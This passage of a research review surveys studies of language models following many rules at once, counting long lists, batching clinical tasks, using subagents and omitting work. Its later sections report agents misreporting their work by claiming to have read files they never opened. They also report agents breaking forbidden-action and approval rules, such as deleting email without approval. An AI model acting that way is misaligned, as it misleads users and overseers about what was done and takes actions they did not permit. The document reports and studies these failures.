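| At most 50 words; a "Reasoning" heading before the answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

In the first pair, Sonnet may have written five bullet points and then added its assumptions as extra bullets. It could have followed both rules by including the assumptions among the five. Conflicts like this are real, since the model follows each rule when given it alone and fails only when given both, but they wouldn't be visible in an average over hundreds of pairs.

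How common these conflicts are is less clear. Anand and Chattaraj estimate that about 12% of the possible pairs conflict, but their 95% confidence interval is 4.6% to 11.6%, which doesn't contain that estimate. At least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a biased method. Sonnet had 41 conflicts, including the impossible pairs, and 42 pairs in which the rules helped each other. For example, a rule that asks for a particular section can give the model a natural place to name its sources.

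The results also contradict the claim that conflicts drive the decline. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models but the steepest decline, which a note in the paper's appendix attributes to the accumulation of rules rather than to conflicts. The models' patterns of conflict are only loosely similar, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.28. Those correlations include the impossible pairs, which every model must fail, so agreement on the other pairs is probably weaker.

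One rule can also make another harder to follow without contradicting it. *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of instructions about videos, found that rules about persona or tone can encourage greetings and introductions, which then break strict limits on length or format.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem because they describe different prompts. In prompts whose contradictions have been removed, most of the decline comes from each rule becoming harder to follow and the failures compounding, though severe conflicts still occur occasionally. Contradictions left in a prompt limit compliance to well below 100%, and a single rule, such as requiring JSON output, can cause half a dozen others to fail.

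When models can't obey every rule, they tend to favor some rules over others. Vasileva also gave them deliberately contradictory rules, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". They usually included the word. When one rule asked for numbers written as digits and another banned digits, they nearly always left the digits out. A user who cares more about the rule that models tend to break would have to say so.

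### What helps

Asking models to plan before writing did not improve accuracy. Vasileva tested a planning prompt on three models against a control prompt of the same length. In the fitted curves, per-task accuracy at *k* = 8 was 64% with either prompt. With the planning prompt, GPT-5.5's all-correct rate fell below 50% at seven rules instead of eight.

A second pass, in which the model checks and revises its own text, helped weaker models more. The all-correct rate across all set sizes rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and didn't change for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's limit rose from seven rules to eight.

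Writing five responses and keeping any that obeys every rule raised the all-correct rate by up to 22 to 24 points in three other models, less than half the gain expected if the attempts were independent. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 67% of the time. The five responses were almost always different, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. This suggests that some sets of rules are much harder than others for a given model, which would also help explain why perfect responses are more common than the simple calculation predicts. The method needs a program that can recognise a perfect response, so it doesn't work for rules about tone or quality.

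Anand and Chattaraj had Sonnet rewrite the list of rules once, before any model used it. The rewrite groups related rules, merges those that overlap, states which rule takes priority in a conflict, and ends with an instruction to check every item. They compared the rewrite with two controls, one padded to the same length and one that only reordered the rules.

| Rules obeyed at *k* = 20 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
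|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 20.4% | 45.3% | 62.7% |
| Rewritten | 32.2% | 50.3% | 56.0% |
| Padded | 21.2% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| Reordered | 21.4% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

On stacks of 8 to 20 rules, rewriting raised the share of rules obeyed by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini. It lowered the share by 1.2 points for Sonnet, which could be chance. The controls suggest that the weaker models gained from the rewriting itself, but the final instruction to check every item may account for some of the gains, since neither control seems to have included it. The researchers also didn't compare the rewrite with a list written by a careful person.

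The rewrite never deletes a rule, so it can't resolve contradictions between rules. A person who notices that a prompt requires both JSON and headings can delete one requirement. Replacing a rule that is hard to follow exactly may also help. For example, a range of 40 to 60 words is easier to hit than exactly 50 and often just as useful.

More reasoning helped more than most of these remedies. In ManyIFEval, o3-mini's all-correct rate with ten rules was 53% at low reasoning effort and 78% at high effort. Xu and colleagues found that turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5-27B's all-correct rate from 22.3% to 37.6%, but made its responses seven to nine times as long. Reasoning lets the model draft, count and revise before it writes the final text. But it can also use up a tight output limit, which may be why some reasoning models did so badly in Vasileva's test.

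One of Vasileva's prompts required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the sentences, counted the words and corrected several mistakes, but in its final answer, two of the three pairs of sentences that should have matched in length still differed by one word. The much older Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing three sentences, adding a fourth and then repeating the first three in reverse order, though hardly any user would want the result.

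Software can handle some rules instead of the model. A program can force the output to be valid JSON while the model writes, or count the words afterwards and ask the model for a correction.

### Why seven rules can be harder than 500 keywords

GPT-5.5 can write a report that includes 500 required words, yet it obeys all seven rules in a mixed set less than half the time. Part of this contrast comes from comparing two different scores. Its 99% on lists of 5,000 keywords is a per-task accuracy, and a report with 99% of its keywords would count as a failure under the all-correct rate. With seven mixed rules, its per-task accuracy was still 84%.

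The same effect makes long mixed lists look almost impossible to follow. Almost no essay in Eliav's test obeyed all 80 rules, of which 75 only required or banned a word and five concerned structure. A model with an independent 95% chance of obeying each rule would write a perfect essay less than 2% of the time. The five structural rules probably made that even less likely, but we can't tell from the all-correct rate whether essays broke those rules or just a few of the word rules.

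The scores don't explain everything, because the newer models included all 500 words on the original keyword lists, a perfect result under either measure. The kind of rule must also matter. A model satisfies a keyword rule once it writes the word, but whether it meets a word count depends on the whole text. A ban on repetition gets harder to obey with every sentence, because the model has already used more words.

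Mixed rules also restrict each other even when they are compatible. Kutomanov argues that every new rule about the same text leaves fewer acceptable texts for the others. Adding a sentence to supply a missing keyword rarely affects the other keywords. In an essay with seven mixed rules, however, the new sentence could put the text over its word limit, repeat a word, break the acrostic and make the sentence count too high.

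## Hundreds of items to classify and count

Unlike mixed rules, film reviews in a list can each be labeled without considering the others. Counting the positive ones should therefore be easy for a model that labels each review correctly. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on lists of up to 2,000 items. With 2,000 items, every model got the total right less than a fifth of the time.

They used eight simple tasks. In five, the model counts the items of one kind: positive film reviews, odd numbers, paragraphs in English, technology news stories, or paragraphs in which "apple" means the company. In two others, it counts mentions of people in sentences or uses of the word "women" in tweets. In the last, it solves addition and subtraction questions and adds up the answers. The model gives one total, which is correct only if it is exact.

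### Keeping only the easy items

The researchers first gave models up to 2,500 items per task, one at a time, and kept only the items that every model got right. Depending on the task, 88% to almost 100% of the items passed. They dropped three other tasks, such as spotting whether two neighbouring words had swapped places, because too few items passed.

"Every model" here means nine of the cheaper ones. Chen and colleagues left GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4 and three others out of the filter. They assume that these models would do about as well on single items, which is reasonable for items this easy. But they report no retest of the passing items one at a time, so we know only that accuracy on single items is close to 100%.

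### How success falls as the list grows

The lists had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 items, with five random samples of each size. Lists of news stories stopped at 200 because the stories are much longer. Models lost a little accuracy between about 20 and 100 items, and every model's accuracy dropped noticeably above 200. At 1,000 items, no model gave the right total more than 40% of the time.

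On lists of fewer than 50 items, average success was above 60% for every task except arithmetic. Some of the arithmetic answers have seven digits, so the model has to get a long sum exactly right as well as each answer.

The next table gives average success for some of the models. The last column is the share of prompts that were too long for the model or led to output the software couldn't read.

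| Model | Right total, average over all list sizes | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4 | 70.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 69.4% | 3.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.3% | 3.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 62.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.7% | 4.2% |

These averages cover all the list sizes, most of which are small. A model that got every list of up to 500 items right and every longer one wrong would average about 82%, the same as GPT-5. A model that got only the lists of up to 100 items right would average about 62%, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's 60.3% doesn't mean that it miscounts four short lists in ten. Newer models have replaced most of these and may handle longer lists.

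Shuffling the items made almost no difference, although order matters a great deal when the items are exam questions.

### How an exact total magnifies small errors

Suppose that a model labels each review correctly 99.9% of the time, however long the list is. The chance that it labels all of them correctly is

0.999^200 ≈ 82% for 200 reviews, and 0.999^2000 ≈ 14% for 2,000.

The total can still be right if opposite errors cancel. The last column below allows for this, assuming that half the reviews are positive and both kinds of error are equally likely.

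| Items | Every label right | Total right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 90% | 91% |
| 200 | 82% | 83% |
| 500 | 61% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 31% |

When a model counts some words it shouldn't and misses others it should count, the errors can cancel out in the total. This hardly affects the success rate on short lists but more than doubles it on lists of 2,000 items. It helps less if a model mostly makes one kind of error, such as overlooking words it should count.

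The reported results are close to these figures. If errors don't cancel, a constant accuracy of 99.9% per item would produce success rates below 40% at 1,000 items and below 20% at 2,000. If they do cancel, an accuracy slightly under 99.8% would also put the success rate below 20% at 2,000. The drop in exactly correct totals is therefore weak evidence that individual items became harder to label.

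A second version of the experiment provides better evidence. In it, 12 of the cheaper models had to write a label for every item before giving the total. At 99.9% accuracy, 2,000-item responses with at least one wrong label would average 2.3 wrong labels, and shorter ones would average fewer. The actual averages, over all list sizes, ranged from 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 117 for Grok 4 Fast. So the models labeled items less accurately in long lists than when given each item alone.

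Only 22% of Grok 4 Fast's responses contained any wrong labels, but those responses contained many. The model may have skipped an item and written each later label next to the wrong item number, which would make about half of the later labels wrong in a balanced list of positive and negative reviews.

### Wrong labels and wrong totals

Chen and colleagues used the second version to sort the failures into six types:

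- Numbering mistake: the labels don't run from 1 to *k*, so some items are missing or extra.
- Label mistake: at least one label is wrong.
- Totalling mistake: every label is right but the total is wrong.
- Combined mistake: both the labels and the total are wrong.
- Unreadable output: the software can't extract an answer.
- Overlong input: the list doesn't fit in the model's context window.

Wrong answers appeared in lists with as few as two items. Above 100 items, combined mistakes made up roughly 25% to 45% of failures. Unreadable output became much more common above 200 items and reached nearly 30% at 2,000. The limit of 20,000 output tokens probably caused some of the unreadable output. Overlong input mainly affected the language task, because text in other languages usually takes more tokens than English.

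The combined mistakes are hard to interpret. A model that mislabels one review and then counts its own labels correctly will still report a wrong total. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they compared the total with the true answer or with the model's own labels. If they used the true answer, the category overstates how often models miscount.

Responses that left items out rarely included a warning to the user. Of 4,620 responses, 171 omitted items, nearly all on lists of 500 or more. Only 27 of the 171 suggested processing the list in batches, and 19 of those 27 came from GPT-5 Nano.

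Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) separated labelling from counting more cleanly in *Oolong*. They asked models questions about long lists of texts, such as which label is the most common, then repeated the test with the correct label printed next to each text. The printed labels raised four models' scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain wasn't consistently larger on longer lists. Most of the loss therefore remained without any labelling to do. Poor counting didn't cause all of the remaining loss, because some questions also required the model to pick out the texts by a particular user or from a particular period.

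Many of the failures in that test were missing answers. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used all its output tokens on reasoning in 64% of cases and returned nothing. GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5 therefore answered about 37% of all the questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 about 17%.

Models can also miscount when they have nothing to label. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven older open models to count the words in lists of 3 to 15. With common words, Qwen2.5-32B was right every time on lists of ten but only 5% of the time on lists of eleven. When a model answered wrongly, a simple linear formula could still recover the right count from its internal activations in 85% to 96% of cases. The error therefore seems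 to arise late, as the model turns the count into an answer. Newer models largely avoid this error on short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly.

Every model eventually miscounted as rows of identical items got longer. Dai and Fan measured the limit for 205 models and found a median of 50 items and a maximum of 627. Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317, apart from a few slips, and then failed abruptly. Turning on reasoning didn't change the median limit across 77 models that could run with or without it. Identical items are especially hard to count because a running tally such as "50 so far" doesn't show which item the model had reached. Numbered reviews don't have that problem, so these limits may not apply to them.

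### Does the number of items matter more than the length?

In the padding test described earlier, lengthening the items without adding more barely changed success rates. Moving the padding to the start or middle of each item made no difference.

Chen and colleagues also calculated rank correlations from data that included the lists made from the longest and shortest items. Success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. Among lists with the same number of items, the correlation with prompt length was between −0.05 and 0.12, too weak to distinguish from zero.

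The correlations are less convincing than the padding test because they seem to combine all the tasks. Arithmetic questions average fewer than five words and have the lowest success rates, while news stories average 371 words. If many of the short prompts are arithmetic, their low scores could hide any tendency toward lower success rates on longer prompts within the other tasks.

Padding has a different weakness, because irrelevant text may be unusually harmless. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and asked for the code. When the surrounding text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. When sentences in the same format filled the same space, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of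 the drop came from sentences that gave the river a different code. The five models tested are very small, and reviews in a list don't contradict each other like this, but the result shows that neutral padding doesn't reproduce the effect of every kind of long prompt.

Holding the length constant and changing the number of items is a more direct test. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) did this in *More Documents, Same Length*, using questions that needed facts from two to four documents. They removed some of the other documents and lengthened the rest to make up the difference. Scores generally rose by 5% to 10% with fewer documents, except for Qwen2, which did about equally well regardless. When the extra documents were on unrelated subjects, more of them even helped the larger models, so the harm seems to come from documents that resemble the relevant ones. However, the model could ignore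 the extra documents in these tests, which it can't do when it has to label every review.

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to counting reviews. They scattered 1 to 20 short records through essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked 12 models, or pairs of related models, how many records there were. In the shortest essays, median accuracy without reasoning fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. These essays were the same length, so the number of records caused the drop. Reasoning improved average accuracy by 28 to 63 points, depending on the model, because it let the models list the records one by one.

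Length also mattered in that test. With five records and reasoning turned on, Gemma-4-E4B fell from 100% in the shortest essays to 43% in the longest, and Ministral 3 8B fell from 97% to 70%. The larger Gemma-4-26B still scored 93% in the longest. Shan and colleagues combine the two effects in the independence baseline, (1 − γ)^*k*, by letting γ, the chance of failure per record, grow with the length of the text. For example, if a longer essay raises γ from 0.5% to 2%, accuracy falls from 98% to 90% with five records, but from 90% to 67% with twenty. Length lowers accuracy more when there are more records to count, so there may be no general answer to whether length or the number of records matters more.

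A longer input can lower accuracy even when there is only one task. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models got worse at mathematics, question answering and programming as the input grew, even when they could recite all the relevant text word for word. Part of that evidence comes from prompts in which the researchers hid the added text from the model but left a gap where it had been. Liu found that such gaps can lower accuracy by themselves. In the secret-code test, hiding 32,000 tokens of random numbers lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving them visible did not lower it at all. But the 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare that shortened reasoning on Olympiad problems lowered accuracy even though they were visible.

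Chen and colleagues' claim therefore holds for lists like those they tested, in which every item is numbered and the added text is easy to ignore. It is less certain when the model first has to find the items in a long document. They also ran the length tests only on the cheaper models, so the results may not apply to the leading ones.

### Batches, code and tools

Chen and colleagues suggest choosing batch sizes by number of items as well as number of tokens. The curve supports this, but they didn't test batches, code or any other remedy, so they can't say which size works best or how much accuracy a user would gain.

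Bertsch and colleagues tested one system with tools, using transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games rather than lists of separate texts. GPT-5 could search the transcripts and run code, for up to five steps, to answer questions such as how many spells the players cast. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts directly, perhaps because a few searches missed many of the events. For lists of separate texts, they note that a program could have the model label each text in its own prompt and then count the labels itself, but they didn't try it.

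## Clinical batches and long work lists: omitted parts and separate workers

A program can send each task to a model in its own prompt and collect the answers, as Bertsch and colleagues suggested for long lists of texts. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested a version of this on clinical tasks in 2026. Two years earlier, many of the same researchers had recommended combining dozens of questions in one prompt to save money.

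### The 2024 advice: up to 50 questions per prompt

In *A strategy for cost-effective large language model use at health system-scale* (2024), Klang, Apakama and colleagues put several clinical notes and many questions about them into one prompt. They ran over 300,000 tests on ten models with real patient data, checking both the answers and the output format. Performance fell as they added questions and notes. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-turbo held up best. After the researchers dealt with the failures they considered fixable, both models could handle up to 50 questions at once. Beyond 50 questions, GPT-4-turbo got worse when the prompts were large. Mount Sinai's *Study Identifies Strategy for AI Cost-Efficiency in Health Care Settings* reports that heavy loads sometimes caused sudden, unpredictable drops in performance.

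Combining 50 questions cut the cost by up to 17-fold. Each question in a batch of *k* costs *S*/*k* + *q*, so a 17-fold saving means the shared notes and instructions (*S*) cost about 24 times as much as one question and its answer (*q*).

### One agent for the batch or one worker per task

In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave agents mixed batches of 5 to 80 tasks. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next step. Each task was to find an abstract in an index of 234,650 cancer papers, extract details from a hospital discharge note, or calculate a drug dose. Each had one correct answer, which the response had to match exactly, apart from capital letters and spaces.

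In the first design, a single agent receives the whole batch, can use every tool, and has up to ten turns per task. In the second, an orchestrator chooses a tool for each task, sends the task to a separate worker that has only that tool, and then merges the answers. The researchers tested both designs on ten batches of each size with four models, all of them now old: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B.

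The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others, on the assumption that each model counts equally in the average.

| Accuracy | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All four models, single agent | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| All four models, separate workers | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, single agent | 96% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, separate workers | 96% | 91.4% |
| Other three models, single agent | 65% | 11% |
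| Other three models, separate workers | 89% | 57% |

With five tasks, GPT-4.1-mini did equally well as a single agent and as separate workers. With 80 tasks, the single agent's score was 62 percentage points lower, while the separate workers' score was fewer than 5 points lower. The separate workers' drop could be due to chance, since the score for batches of five is based on only 50 tasks.

### Where the token saving comes from

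A model doesn't remember its earlier turns, so the software normally sends it the whole conversation again each time, including the results from every tool. If each turn adds *c* tokens, the total input over *n* turns is

*c* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

which grows roughly with the square of *n*. Sixteen times as many turns would use up to 256 times as many tokens. GPT-4.1-mini's total as a single agent grew 156-fold when the batch grew from 5 tasks to 80.

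| GPT-4.1-mini | Tokens, 5 tasks | Tokens, 80 tasks | Per task, 5 tasks | Per task, 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 25,000 | 3,900,000 | 5,000 | 48,750 |
| Separate workers | 3,700 | 60,000 | 740 | 750 |

The workers' cost per task hardly changed with batch size, because each worker's conversation ends after one task. For this model, the saving was 65-fold at 80 tasks and about sevenfold at five. Separate workers took three times as long as the single agent on batches of five, but about a third as long on batches of 80.

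This also explains why the two Mount Sinai experiments had opposite results on cost. A model that answers 50 questions in one response reads everything once, but an agent that works through 80 tasks over hundreds of turns rereads the finished tasks on every later turn. Combining tasks therefore saves money when they share a lot of text and need only one response, while separating them does so when each has its own material and needs several turns.

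### Why separate workers still lost accuracy

Average accuracy with separate workers fell by 25 points, even though each worker sees only its own task and shouldn't be affected by the number of other tasks in the batch.

The orchestrator is the most likely source of the loss, because it still handles the whole list. It has to match every task with a tool, keep track of which answer belongs to which task, and return all 80 answers in valid JSON. If a model does this job, that model is itself working on a combined prompt. Klang and colleagues don't report how many errors came from choosing tools, from the workers or from merging the answers, so this explanation is a guess. If tasks are already labeled by type, ordinary software could route them and merge the answers.

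The researchers suggest that larger models' performance declines less when they are given many tasks at once. To rank the four models by size, they assume that GPT-4.1-mini is the largest, but OpenAI hasn't published its size.

### What else differs between the two designs

The single agent and the separate workers differ in more than the number of tasks per prompt. The single agent has to choose among all the tools, while each worker has only one. The single agent's conversation also fills up with old notes and abstracts, which make it longer and more varied. Llama-2-70B normally has a context window of 4,096 tokens, so large batches may not have fit. Many large single-agent batches with Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B returned no JSON, and one such failure can lose every answer in the batch.

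Some of these differences probably matter even in small batches, since the three weaker models scored about 23 points lower as single agents than as separate workers with only five tasks. GPT-4.1-mini did equally well in both designs with five tasks, so the choice of tools can't be its main problem. Its collapse at 80 tasks must come from something that grows with the batch, such as the number of tasks, the length of the conversation or the length of the final output. Clearing the single agent's conversation after each task would help to separate these causes, but the researchers didn't try it.

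*RobotUse* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison for a system that controls robots. It compares several subagents, each working in its own conversation, with one agent doing everything in a single conversation, keeping the model, tools, role instructions and turn limits the same. The subagents succeeded in 54 of 120 attempts and the single agent in 49, a difference that could easily be chance. But the subagents used about 597,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 2.9 million for the single agent. The cost fell by a factor of only 2.4, rather than about five, presumably because providers charge less for input the model has recently processed. Separate conversations can therefore save many tokens without clearly improving results, at least when the parts belong to one job.

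### When separate workers cost more

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested separate workers on 354 programming tasks. They ran three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, with and without subagents. With subagents, the agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, and the overall change in the share of tasks fully solved ranged from a loss of 11.9 percentage points to a gain of 2.3. On short bug fixes, Claude Code's success rate fell from 83% to 59%. Subagents helped in some larger projects, such as building a code repository from a written specification, where Codex's success rate rose from 34.6% to 57.7% on 26 tasks.

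Clinical tasks are short and independent, and they arrive already separated. But a coding agent has to divide the project itself, explain the shared code to each subagent and combine the results, all of which uses tokens.

Delegation can also cause omissions. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. It divided 22 commands among 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Time ran out before it could combine or test their work. The subagent responsible for the `seq` command had never written the code, so the submitted program lacked that command. The program passed only 92 of 440 tests.

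### Why a missing part is hard to notice

A reader can check a wrong answer because it is on the page, but can find an omission only by comparing the response with the request, part by part. When a model reviews files for faults, a file with no warning may be fine, or the model may never have opened it.

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, found omissions even in answers to short requests. They asked GPT-4o for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, and it stopped after five without saying that any were missing. It left out two of five topics in an explanation of quantum mechanics. When they asked for a 1,000-word essay, it wrote 326 words.

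The test used only three prompts and two older model families, so it can't show how common omissions are. The models could write more, since an extra instruction to be exhaustive lengthened GPT-4o's essay to 988 words. The same instruction slightly shortened its list of challenges, from 299 words to 269.

### Files that agents never opened

Current coding agents leave out much larger parts of their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files and write a one-page report. The jobs included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next few weeks. In the prompts, the researchers also asked the agents to explain what their review had covered.

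The researchers checked the record of each agent's tool calls to see which files it had read. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. For each of these incomplete reviews, a second model then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files.

| What the report told the user | Share of incomplete reviews |
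|---|---|
| Claimed to have read everything | 52.8% |
| Left the gap undisclosed | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 19.6% |

The first two rows add up to about 80%. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 files of a payments program, "not a sample", but had left 46 unopened, including one with a fault that its review missed. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 files, which a reader could easily take to mean that it had read them, but it had never opened 85.

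The context window can't explain the gaps, because every collection fitted easily into every proprietary model's window. The security audit was only about 17,000 tokens. But the researchers didn't vary the number of files within a job, so they can't say how much more often agents skip files when there are more of them. They also designed the jobs to demand thorough reading, after finding that simpler collections didn't reliably cause the problem, so the 67.9% is not an estimate for ordinary reviews.

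Agents that skipped files missed more of the faults that Smyth and colleagues had planted. Those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the faults, and those that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, compared with 32% for agents that had read at least part of every file. When agents admitted the review was incomplete, their users at least had a reason to look further. The three figures combine jobs of different difficulty, so part of the difference may come from which jobs the agents left incomplete.

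### Subagents read more files

Smyth and colleagues also tested separate workers directly. Six models each did the same five jobs both with instructions to use subagents and with instructions not to, for 1,200 runs in total.

| | Without subagents | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Files read, at least in part | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted faults reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
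| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, because a larger share of the incomplete reviews misled the user. However, far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. A user who asks for subagents is therefore less likely to receive a misleading report, but has even less reason to trust a report that doesn't mention any gaps.

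### Stopping before the list is finished

Agents also stop early even when they have plenty of tool calls left. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested five models on simulated business work such as logistics and finance. They measured the size of each job by the tokens that a reference solution exchanged with its tools. On average, the models completed 90.4% of the individual goals on jobs of about 64,000 tokens, but only 46.8% on jobs of about a million.

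Running out of tool calls explains little of this. In 54% of the failed million-token jobs where the agent submitted a final answer, it had completed less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of its allowed tool calls. The figure for the smallest jobs was 2.4%. DeepSeek-R1 similarly skipped questions in lists of competition problems. The goals in the business jobs depend on one another, though, so one missing result can block several later ones, and the larger jobs are harder as well as longer.

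*OS-Marathon* (2026), a test of repetitive office work such as filing expense claims, gives two possible reasons why agents stop early. Agents picked the next item in no fixed order, which made it hard to check that they had covered every item. They may also have taken a message such as "Invoice submitted successfully" to mean that the whole job was done.

### Checks that reveal an omission

**Counting the parts** works if the count comes from the output or tool records rather than from the model's own summary. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the correct total of 240 proofs in its false report, so a reader who checked only that number would have found nothing wrong. A general quality score can miss omissions too. GPT-4o's list of challenges scored 0.90 out of 1 on Ma and Liu's automatic measure of topic coverage, although it contained only five of the eight items. Once software has found the missing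 parts, it can send them back to the model. This worked very well for required words, but Ma and Liu suggest it for longer requests without having tested it.

**An answer slot for each part**, such as a numbered line or a named JSON field, makes an omission visible as a blank. Chen and colleagues' numbered labels exposed skipped items this way. But a filled slot doesn't prove that the model did the work, and the answers can still affect one another. In a test described in *Judged in Company* (2026), models gave a separate verdict on each item in a batch, and replacing the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26% of the verdicts. None of these experiments compared file reviews with and without a slot for every file, so it isn't known whether slots would make agents open more files.

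Some evidence supports **checking each part separately**. Before the main test, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model could find every planted fault when it received only the relevant files. In the full reviews, agents reported only 83% of the faults whose evidence they had read completely. But a separate check can also fail. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof.

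A reminder to report progress is a poor substitute for these checks. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a reminder at the end of the prompt made agents less likely to omit a required progress report, but their reports hardly matched their tool calls any better.

The evidence needed to catch a mistake is often already in the agent's record. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The researchers estimate that an independent checker could have caught the problem in 74% of the runs. They based this estimate on a language model's reading of the records, and nobody has rerun the tasks with such a checker.

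## Safety rules, filters and attacks under combined requests

Companies that build products on a language model usually put their rules in a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Some rules concern format, such as a word limit, and others concern safety, such as never deleting an email without approval. The model receives both as text, so when the list is long, it can fail to follow a safety rule just as it can fail to follow a formatting rule. Breaking a safety rule can do far more harm, because the user may never recover the deleted email.

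### Operators' rules in long prompts

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 20 rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required the model to write a particular piece of text under a particular condition. They triggered every rule once and counted a conversation as a success only if the model followed all of them. As the number of rules grew, the success rate of all five models approached zero, although the rules did not conflict and no user tried to break them.

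This rate counts only cases where the model followed every rule, so ordinary error explains much of the fall. A model with an independent 80% chance of following each rule would follow all 20 about 1% of the time. More rules also meant longer conversations, since each rule needed its own trigger. The real system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected averaged 5.1 rules, and the same model would follow all of those about a third of the time.

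Newer models can follow more rules at once, but they still fail more often as the number grows. In Eliav's essay test, Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all the rules 94% of the time with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. Putting the rules in the system prompt didn't reliably make models obey them. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku obeyed by 6.6 percentage points, lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5.

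None of those rules concerned safety. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) came closer. It tested agents on 65 office jobs, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Programs checked an average of 12.7 criteria per job, and 28% of the criteria covered forbidden actions, such as filing a termination ticket that the handbook ruled out. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of its attempts, about what a 92% chance of meeting each criterion would produce. Allowing one miss roughly doubled the leading models' scores. Some agents carried out a required check and then acted against its result, so they hadn't simply overlooked the rule.

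Obeying prohibitions and finishing the work are different abilities. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, 165 tasks came with explicit prohibitions, and models obeyed every prohibition in 84.8% to 95.2% of those tasks. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record on prohibitions but ranked 14th of 16 overall. An agent that does little has few chances to break a rule, so a high compliance score can result from weak work as well as from careful rule-following.

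### Rules from many turns earlier

Models can also stop following a safety rule because other work comes between the rule and the moment it applies. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 103 scenarios in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. In one, the user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting anything. After some unrelated, harmless exchanges, the user asks it to continue the cleanup. The table shows how often models finished the job but broke the rule.

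| Model | Long conversation, rule repeated in the request | Short conversation, rule only stated earlier | Long conversation, rule only stated earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
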